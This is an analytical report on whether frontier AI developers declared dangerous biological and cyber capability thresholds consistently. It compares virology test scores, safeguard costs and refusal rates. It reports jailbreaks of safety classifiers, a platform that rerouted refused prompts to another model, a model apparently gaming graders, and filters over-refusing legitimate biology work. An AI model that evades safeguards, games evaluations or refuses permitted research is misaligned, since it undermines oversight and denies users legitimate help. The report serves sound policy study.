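SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) repeats the finding and attributes it to the framework of 30 June (FAIF). The company wrote that Grok 4.6 "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge" and that the framework "defines the capability thresholds". The published framework does not define them, so if numerical thresholds exist, they must be in an internal document.

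The model's scores give a rough idea of where any thresholds would have to be. SpaceXAI treats the VCT as a "safety-threshold evaluation", and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on it with production safeguards off. If the company has set a threshold for that test, it is above that score, which is more than three times the average for expert virologists. A developer could defend such a high threshold by arguing that written tests overstate practical ability, but SpaceXAI does not argue this in the card or the framework.

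These findings are still a real change from 2025. Because xAI tested the models without safeguards, "below the threshold" is a claim about capability, as it was when Google cleared Gemini 3 Pro. Unlike xAI, Google had published the definition of the level it said the model had not reached, and it described the evidence about real-world harm. SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and reported that they corroborated its results on cyber capability, but it mentions no similar check of the biological finding.

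The company launched Grok 4.7 on 21 September with a new, larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes "an entirely new safeguard stack" and invitation-only access for security partners to the model's offensive cyber abilities. The announcement does not mention a capability threshold. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported in November that xAI was still training the next model.

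### xAI's case against refusing too much

SpaceXAI explains its reasoning most fully in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (September 2026). It argues that a model that refuses to help with ordinary biology hinders doctors, researchers and the people who monitor outbreaks. SpaceXAI considers this risk "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use".

The company cited an evaluation by LatchBio, which makes benchmarks for biological work, as evidence that it had found a good balance. LatchBio gave models routine tasks alongside 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard, for instance in a mislabelled data file. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model tested scored above 50% on both. This is a good relative result on a difficult test, but Grok 4.6 still did not refuse about four in ten of the hazardous tasks.

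SpaceXAI gives too little support for its claim that the two risks are equally serious. Excessive refusals are frequent and mostly do modest harm, while help with a weapon would be rare but could be catastrophic. Comparing them requires an estimate of how often each happens and how bad it would be, which the company does not provide.

Concern about refusals is also a poor reason for not making a declaration, because a developer can say that a model may have reached a threshold and still set its filters to block only a narrow range of requests. Anthropic set out to do this with its first classifiers for Claude Opus 4. SpaceXAI has explained how it weighs safety against usefulness, but not how it decided that Grok was below a threshold.

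### How Meta came to declare

Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025, already had the three ratings Meta uses today and the same rule for releasing high-risk models. A model was high risk if it gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, but not enough to carry it out. Meta reserved "critical" for a model that would uniquely enable such a scenario, and promised to stop development if it could not mitigate the risk.

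Two months later Meta released the first Llama 4 models with open weights. It wrote in the model card that it had used expert-designed tests to assess whether the models could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. It published neither the scores nor a risk rating for biology. It also concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes through cyberattacks, but again published no results. Since the framework barred the release of high-risk models, a reader could infer that Meta had rated Llama 4 moderate, though Meta neither stated this nor gave evidence to check it.

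Meta first declared a dangerous-capability threshold in April 2026, when it rated a new model, Muse Spark, high risk before safeguards. In July it said it could not rule out high risk in biology or cyber for Muse Spark 1.1, a precautionary declaration like those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had made the year before.

Meta kept Muse Spark closed, which made it much easier to release the model even with a high-risk rating. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals and run it without the developer's filters. If Meta had found that a model like Llama 4 was high risk before safeguards, reducing that risk to moderate would therefore have been very hard, and Meta's own rule would have prevented the release. With a closed model, Meta could make the same finding, add safeguards that users cannot remove, and sell access. This does not show that Meta closed the model for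 safety reasons, because it also had commercial reasons to stop giving its best model away.

### What Chinese developers published

METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, and none was Chinese. One Chinese company, Z.ai (then called Zhipu), had promised to write a framework as one of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments. The main Chinese developers' reports on their 2025 models included some safety testing, but, like xAI's limits, it mostly measured how the models behaved.

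- DeepSeek added a safety assessment to the version of its R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. It compared how often R1 and other models gave unsafe answers, and judged R1's own safety to be moderate, at about the level of an older OpenAI model.
- Moonshot tested Kimi K2, released in July 2025, with adversarial prompts on subjects that included chemical and biological weapons. The test measured whether the model responded safely.
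- Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 in the same month on a set of multiple-choice questions about safe conduct, covering matters such as illegal activity, privacy and mental health.
- Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, from May 2025, covers general abilities such as mathematics and coding, and has no assessment of dangerous capabilities.

None of these tests shows what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals. That is the more important measurement, because all four developers released these models with open weights. DeepSeek acknowledged part of the problem in the *Nature* paper, warning that better reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable if someone jailbroke the model, and that further training of a public model could undo its protections. This is a frank warning from a developer without a published threshold, but like xAI's remark about frontier models and bioweapons,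 it is too general to count as a finding.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also builds models, and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, published a Chinese framework with thresholds in July 2025. It defines "red lines", which no model should cross, and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where routine deployment is acceptable. If a model is between the yellow and red lines, the developer should strengthen mitigations and control who can use it. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

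The laboratory applied the scheme to recent Chinese and American models in a technical report that same month and found that none crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it called for more detailed study.

The wording is almost the same as in the American precautionary declarations, but the claim is weaker. A yellow line is an early warning, closer to Google's alert threshold than to its critical capability level. The finding also came mostly from an outside assessor, which could not require DeepSeek or Alibaba to add a safeguard or delay a release. Still, the finding showed that a Chinese institution could run the tests and publish unfavorable results, including about Chinese models.

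## Whether the undeclared models were as capable

Treatment was unequal only if models of similar ability received different findings. The findings are on record, but ability is harder to compare because most developers test mainly their own models, each using its own methods.

The VCT is the best common measure for biology. Several developers and outside testers have published scores on it, and its questions cover the unwritten know-how of a virology laboratory. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI judged it much more informative about weapons risk than the two other tests developers use most, which draw on published or textbook knowledge.

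### Scores on the virology test

xAI published two scores for Grok 4 in August 2025. In April 2026 xAI gave a lower one, alongside its score for Grok 4.20. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from the same month, the company compared Muse Spark with three rivals' models and its own older Llama 4 Maverick. SecureBio, which helped to write the VCT, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, and did the same for a later model in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Expert virologists average about 22%.

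| Model | Tester and date | Test version | Safeguards during the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, through the API | xAI, August 2025 | Text-only questions | Off | 60% |
| Grok 4, on the web | xAI, August 2025 | Text-only questions | Off | 71% |
| Grok 4 | xAI, April 2026 | Not specified | Off | 55% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI, April 2026 | Not specified | Off | 54% |
| Muse Spark | Meta, April 2026 | Multiple-response format | Model's own refusals on; refused answers dropped | 49.7% |
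| GPT-5.4 | Meta, April 2026 | Same | Same | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, April 2026 | Same | Same | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Meta, April 2026 | Same | Same | 41.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, April 2026 | Same | Same | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | SecureBio, April 2026 | All 322 questions, with images | API filter off; no refusals | 52.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release | SecureBio, late 2026 | Full test, with images | Filters off; refused answers dropped | About 61% |

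Meta's five rows are the easiest to compare, because one team ran all of them. Muse Spark, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within three points of each other, which is too close to rank them. SecureBio's results suggest a different order. In its tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored every expert who had taken the VCT, and no OpenAI model did so until GPT-5.5.

The Grok scores are harder to use. xAI's figures for Grok 4 range from 55% to 71%, a spread more than five times the gap between Meta's top three. In August 2025 xAI used only the 101 questions without images, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. xAI does not explain the lower score of April 2026. It may have added the image questions, which could have lowered the score, since Grok 4 got only 29% on a separate test of reading scientific figures. But Grok 4.20 got 66% on that test and still did no better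 than Grok 4 on the VCT, which counts against this explanation.

xAI's method may also produce higher scores than other testers would find. SecureBio described GPT-5.5's 52.0% as the highest VCT score of any leading model it had tested, in the same month that xAI published 54% and 55% for its own models. Either SecureBio had not tested those models or the two testers measured differently. SecureBio runs every model with identical settings, so its scores are the most comparable with each other.

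Refusals also make scores harder to compare. When a tester drops the questions a model refused, each model is scored on a slightly different set of questions. This matters most for the models that refuse most often. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 more than 90%. Meta left Anthropic's models out of its biology comparison for this reason. The table therefore can't be used to compare Grok 4 with Claude Opus 4, the first model that any of these companies declared.

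Other shared tests are even less useful. On the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, Grok 4.20 scored 91%, Muse Spark 88.4% and Llama 4 Maverick 85.9%. Llama 4 was close behind the others, although its VCT score was only about half of theirs. A developer could truthfully say that its model matches the frontier on WMDP, but the same is true of almost every other recent model.

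Developers' own trials with human participants would be better evidence, but they seldom include a rival's model. For example, Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody knew how o4-mini would have done in the planning trial that Anthropic used to judge Opus 4.

### Meta's bottleneck tests

To test more than general laboratory knowledge, Meta worked with Faculty, an AI company, to build a set of "bottleneck" tasks, each representing a difficulty that would normally stop an attacker. Fifteen tasks concern chemical weapons, sixteen concern biological weapons, and thirteen cover operational matters such as planning and secrecy. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least 50% of the points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%.

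Meta could not send such sensitive material to rivals' servers, so it compared Muse Spark only with open-weight models it could run itself. It did not name them. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model was at least possibly enabling.

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 67% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Biological | 50% | 56% | 25% | 29% |
| Operational | 92% | 92% | 62% | 33% |

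Model A did about as well as Muse Spark. It passed the mark on one more biological task and two fewer chemical ones. (Meta reports 53% for Muse Spark on the biological tasks in its text but 50% in its charts.) These results were a large part of why Meta rated Muse Spark high risk before safeguards, so by the same reasoning Model A would be high risk too. Models B and C were far behind, which shows that open-weight models vary too much to judge as a group.

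The tests have weaknesses. Model A graded all the answers, including its own. The experts disagreed about which mistakes should count as fatal, so Meta left fatal mistakes out of the scoring, and an answer that would fail in practice could still count as enabling. On the other hand, Meta tested the models without internet access or other tools, so the results probably understate their ability. Meta also asked a second group of specialists to read some of Muse Spark's answers, and they agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta reports no such review of Model A.

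Because Meta did not name Model A, nobody can hold the result against a particular developer. Among the open-weight models that Meta did name, Kimi K2.5 came closest to Muse Spark. Kimi K2.5 scored 53.8% on the human pathogens test, against 55.7% for Muse Spark, and averaged 43% on five computational biology tasks, against 46%. The gap on the VCT was wider, at eight points. These scores do not establish that Kimi K2.5 is Model A.

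### How far behind the Chinese models were

Governments have tested Chinese models more thoroughly than the models' own developers have, though mostly for general ability and hacking skill. The main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

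P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a typical task. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public.

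The eight-month figure is an average across fields, and the gap in science was smaller. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on a test of expert scientific reasoning, between Opus 4.6 at 72% and GPT-5.5 at 79%. Most of its overall lag came from hacking, software and abstract reasoning. None of the nine benchmarks measures help with biological weapons.

CAISI found a shorter lag for the next strong Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

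CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models. But CAISI graded whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct, so the result shows weak safeguards without establishing how capable the model is in biology.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested models' abilities in hacking and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Such a comparison can make the more compliant model look better than it is relative to the others, because a refusal hides what a model could have done.

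How capable Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026 depended heavily on the test. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking for website design. A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 real browser vulnerabilities, it never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for an average of 20.

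In biology, the laboratory software company LatchBio found in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3 was close to Opus 4.6, which makes it about five months behind. LatchBio's benchmarks cover drug development and genetic data, not pathogens. The company also noticed that Kimi K3 spent much of its reasoning guessing how an imagined grader would mark it, which may help explain why it does so well in public rankings.

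A lag of several months does not by itself justify leaving a model undeclared, because the developers' thresholds describe absolute risk. A model that trails the current best can still cross a threshold by matching an earlier model that crossed it. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology in August 2025. If DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning would have called for a precautionary declaration. Older Chinese models had already outscored the experts on the VCT. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6%, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

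Inferring dangerous biological capability from general ability is the weak step in this argument. Two models with equal scores in mathematics and coding may differ in virology, for instance because one developer removed hazardous material from the training data. Meta's scores for Kimi K2.5 and SaferAI's findings on GLM-5.2 suggest that Chinese developers' models did not lag much further in biology than in other fields, but this evidence covers only two models.

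### Whether declaring was too cautious

Equal scores could also mean that the companies that declared were wrong. The first declarations depended mainly on written tests, which can rule out the danger when a model scores low but are ambiguous when it scores high. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological testing of eight developers in June 2025 and concluded that such tests did not provide strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a weapon.

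Some of the tests were poor imitations of the real problem. In one common test, the model has to find errors that the test's creators inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Anthropic's planning trial set the threshold for significant extra risk at five times the average score without Claude. That works out at 125%, which would be impossible if the scale stopped at 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the range.

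Beating experts on the VCT is also weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. Cai (2025), a SecureBio researcher, noted in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that GPT-4o already matched the median virologist. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and OpenAI never declared that it had reached a threshold. If expert-level scores were enough to meet a threshold, every developer in the table was late to declare it.

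The best evidence for the sceptics came in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Some had help from AI models of mid-2025 and others had only the internet. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the core set of tasks. Across all the tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A smaller study by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in which ten novices tried to make bacteria produce a human protein, also found no significant effect.

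The trial by Hong and colleagues is close to the study that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lacked in 2025, and it used models of the same generation. With these results, all three would have had a respectable argument, but not proof, that their thresholds were unmet. The interval for AI's effect runs from making novices somewhat less successful to more than doubling their success, so a developer that has to rule out significant uplift could not do so with this trial. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

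Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the evidence made the risk plausible and no available test could rule it out. They also considered two common objections overstated. One is that written tests miss hands-on skill, but virologists do not seem to regard this as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and some unwritten knowledge can be put into words. The other is that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, but many people already have access to one.

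Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go much further. They argue that experts exaggerate the importance of unwritten skill, pointing to a terrorist who taught himself difficult chemistry. They obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA from three 2024 models, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user. Their evidence is weaker than the trial's because no novice tried to follow the instructions. xAI cites the paper in both model cards as its source for the statement that frontier models lower the barrier to bioweapons. It therefore cannot easily defend its silence by saying that written tests overstate the danger.

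The sceptics' case also weakens with each new generation of models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT, and SecureBio got nearly the same result with a revised version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biology tasks as novices without it. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks for their plans with the model's help and 37% with the internet alone, although no plan was fully workable.

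None of these newer studies tested novices in a laboratory with a 2026 model, so the finding by Hong and colleagues remains the best direct evidence of what beginners can do there. Written tests are also nearing the limit of what they can measure. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* explains that experts cannot write and check questions that are too hard for themselves. OpenAI has begun to try other methods. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one test in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments and another in which it runs a simulated laboratory. Both test the model alone, so they don't measure what a beginner could do with it.

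Even if the declarations were too cautious, the companies still treated similar models differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would then be open to criticism for requiring too much evidence before ruling out dangerous capabilities, and xAI would have reached the right conclusion without publishing its argument.

### Which pairs of models support the charge

The strongest case against xAI comes from comparing Grok 4.20 with Meta's Muse Spark. Both companies published their results in April 2026, and Grok 4.20 scored 54% on the VCT against 49.7% for Muse Spark. Even if xAI's method added a few points to Grok's score, the models would be about level. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk before safeguards, while xAI reported only that Grok 4.20 with safeguards was not significantly riskier than earlier models. There is no bottleneck test of Grok, so nobody can say whether it would have done as well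 on the tasks that mattered most to Meta.

The 2025 comparison between Grok 4 and the first declared models is weaker because they have no common score, but it still favours the charge. xAI's lowest figure for Grok 4 is higher than Meta's figure for GPT-5.4, a successor to the model that OpenAI treated as High. The difference in treatment probably continued in 2026, when SpaceXAI reported 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and called it below threshold. Three months later, SecureBio scored GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61%, though the two testers may again have measured differently.

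Muse Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the best-measured pair because Meta tested both in the same way. It found them nearly equal. Google had concluded that its previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not reach even the early-warning threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons. If Google took the same view of Gemini 3.1 Pro, two companies with published thresholds disagreed about similarly capable models. That would show how much room the definitions leave for interpretation, and would be poor evidence that Google was hiding something.

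Among open-weight models, the charge fits the unnamed Model A and, with less certainty, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rests only on general ability. It does not fit Model B, Model C or Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick scored only four points above the experts on the VCT and was released before any of the declarations.

The evidence on hacking mostly supports the companies that made no declaration. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of a standard set of hacking challenges. Muse Spark solved 65.4%, and Meta rated its cyber risk as moderate or lower. Both results are consistent with the companies' making no declaration. Kimi K3 was far below the leading American models, and its results give no reason to think it belonged at the Critical level that OpenAI later assigned to Astra. The gap may be closing, however. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports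 that in August 2026 Z.ai presented its next model, GLM-5.3, as a help to defenders and acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights once they were public. Chinese developers had rarely given such a warning about a particular model, but Z.ai did not tie it to a capability threshold.

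## What declaring costs a developer and what it earns

Some developers have declared that their models may reach dangerous-capability thresholds, while others with similarly capable models have not. A common explanation is that a company that honestly calls its own model dangerous loses customers to rivals that don't. Testing this explanation requires separating the cost of safeguards from the cost of declaring, because a developer that declares nothing may also pay for safeguards, as xAI did with its filters on Grok 4. The cost of declaring is only what the developer would have saved by adding the same safeguards without a declaration.

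### What safeguards cost to run

The best public figures concern the classifiers that Anthropic uses to screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power, and later a second generation that needs very little.

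| | First generation, improved version | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless queries | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of queries |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in a public contest | None in 1,700 hours of attempts |

An answer that cost ten cents to produce without classifiers would have cost about 12.4 cents with the first generation of classifiers and would cost about 10.1 cents with the second. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes the saving to a simple probe that checks every conversation by reading the model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. Anthropic had first tried a classifier that read each question together with its answer, which more than halved the number of successful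 attacks but increased computing use by 50%.

Anthropic published the method, so rivals can copy it without repeating Anthropic's failed attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that no attacker found a single method that drew answers to all eight forbidden questions that were at least half as complete as an unprotected model's.

The refusal figures are less certain than the computing figures. The 0.38-percentage-point increase is about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first generation, the sample came from free and Pro users of Anthropic's own chat service. It therefore shows little about laboratories and security firms, which are much more likely to trigger the filters.

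Anthropic has not published what it costs to protect a model's weights. Two people must authorise access to them, and staff computers run only approved software, which probably slows some work. But Anthropic found that limiting the flow of data out of its systems required learning how data moved through them, which made it better at detecting attacks. A developer whose weights are worth billions of dollars would also have commercial reasons to protect them.

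A developer that stays silent may still save money by using weaker safeguards. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Far.ai's count is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, since the testers and methods differed, but it suggests that two companies can both truthfully say they have filters and get very different protection from them. A developer that has declared a threshold has usually also said what its safeguards must achieve, so it would find it harder to weaken them unnoticed, and that part of the safeguard cost does come from declaring.

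### Refused work in biology and security

A refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for a company that sells mainly to programmers, but the refusals fall mostly on a few kinds of customer. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports broader results from the benchmark that SpaceXAI cited in Grok 4.6's favour. Sixteen combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the 61 legitimate tasks, and Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than tasks that concealed a hazard, apparently because the filters reacted to words such as "pathogen".

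Most of these refusals came from the developers' filters, not the models themselves. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model declined only 4%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google added filters of this kind when they made their first declarations, so the safeguards that accompany a declaration do hinder legitimate research. LatchBio sells software to laboratories and has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but it has published the tasks' results for others to inspect.

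SecureBio found much less wrongful refusal when it put 144 harmless biology questions to 52 models for *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Almost every model answered almost every question, and the lowest score was 75%. Most of the wrongful refusals were of questions close to dangerous subjects.

The two results are compatible because SecureBio used single questions, while LatchBio used long research tasks full of technical terms, any of which could set off a filter. A student would rarely notice the safeguards, but a virologist using an AI agent might run into them every day.

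SecureBio's results also show that how often a model refuses dangerous questions does not closely follow whether its developer has declared thresholds. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter, and it answered harmless questions as often as before. Over the same period, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 both came to refuse fewer dangerous questions, although OpenAI had been declaring thresholds since 2025 and xAI had declared none.

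### Evidence that customers switch

There is little direct evidence that customers leave a developer because of its safeguards, and in none of the documented cases did a customer leave because of a declaration.

The closest evidence is a small comparison by two scientists, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, published on bede.im as *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). They asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, helps to remove human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick, an expert on the subject, gave the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 85%. The older Claude Opus 5 also answered and scored 75%. The scientists concluded that researchers in fields Anthropic considers risky will need a backup model.

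This was only one question, and the grader knew the purpose of the exercise. The scientists also had a financial reason to switch, since DeepSeek's best answer cost five cents and Opus 5's cost $2.15. But the two Claude models make a useful comparison, because Anthropic had said it would treat both as reaching its lower biological threshold, yet only the newer one refused. The difference must therefore come from how Anthropic set its safeguards, or from chance, and not from whether it had made a declaration.

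Software can also switch users to another model automatically. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic refused to help with a grant proposal for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. It later discovered that the researchers were using a platform that sent rejected prompts to another model. The platform also got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, so Anthropic had not meant to serve these customers. But the same kind of software could redirect an ordinary laboratory's refused requests just as easily. The laboratory might keep its subscription, and the developer would see only slightly lower use.

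Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Next Web mentions this as an argument for open models but does not explain why Hugging Face chose that model. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it might have preferred one anyway.

In the best-known dispute between a customer and a developer over limits on use, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it drop the restrictions. The dispute shows that a large government customer may object strongly to such limits, but it had nothing to do with capability thresholds, since Anthropic could have set the same limits on a model far below every threshold.

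### Delayed and restricted releases

A developer that restricts access to its strongest model gives up sales. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that some companies' policies are slowing public access to AI agents that use biological tools. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of its restricted Mythos model, it sent biology and cybersecurity requests to a less capable model and told users it had done so.

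Anthropic also weakened Fable's help with some work by AI researchers and developers, this time without notifying them. It estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected to the secrecy because they thought a tool should either do the job or notify the user that it won't. The reaction suggests that hidden safeguards hurt a developer's reputation even when they affect few people.

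Restricting access to a model can lose a developer sales, but the developer can also sell the restricted access as a product. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags ‘High’ Cyber Risk as State AGs Warn Industry* reports that OpenAI accompanied its warning about cyber risk with plans to give qualifying defenders controlled access to enhanced capabilities. Some of those defenders may pay more for a model they could not otherwise use.

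The most expensive interruption so far came from the US government. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying this was the only way to comply with the Trump administration's export restrictions on them. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might make investors doubt whether the company, recently valued at $965 billion, could stay at the cutting edge. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, one interviewee warned that blunt restrictions could slow security repairs and hurt defenders.

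Officials could have imposed the same export limits on a model whose developer had said nothing about its dangers, so the limits should not be counted as a consequence of declaring a threshold. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials that researchers had found a way through Fable 5's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) adds a second reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos 5. Anthropic's publicity about what Mythos could do may have made officials more alert to the danger, but there is no way to tell how much.

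### Headlines and lawsuits

A developer that declares a dangerous capability risks alarming coverage that a silent developer mostly avoids. The day after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid ...* (Nolan, 2025) introduced it in Fortune as a product for booking travel, making slides and perhaps building a biological weapon. Nolan reported OpenAI's caveat about the evidence, but also wrote that the High rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Press coverage can easily make a precautionary declaration sound like a confirmed danger. xAI's statement that frontier models in general lower the barrier to bioweapons gave reporters no such story about Grok.

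Anthropic's plans to go public brought more coverage of this sort. Mills counted 69,800 words on risks to investors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Nolan quoted the Anthropic filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). But Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic believes that frankness about danger can put investors off.

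Legal exposure is a more serious drawback, and the clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a High model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. Because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, a violation could mean millions of dollars in fines.

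*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Whoever is right, the accusation depended on the High rating. Had OpenAI rated the model lower, the Midas Project would first have had to prove the rating wrong, which is much harder for an outsider.

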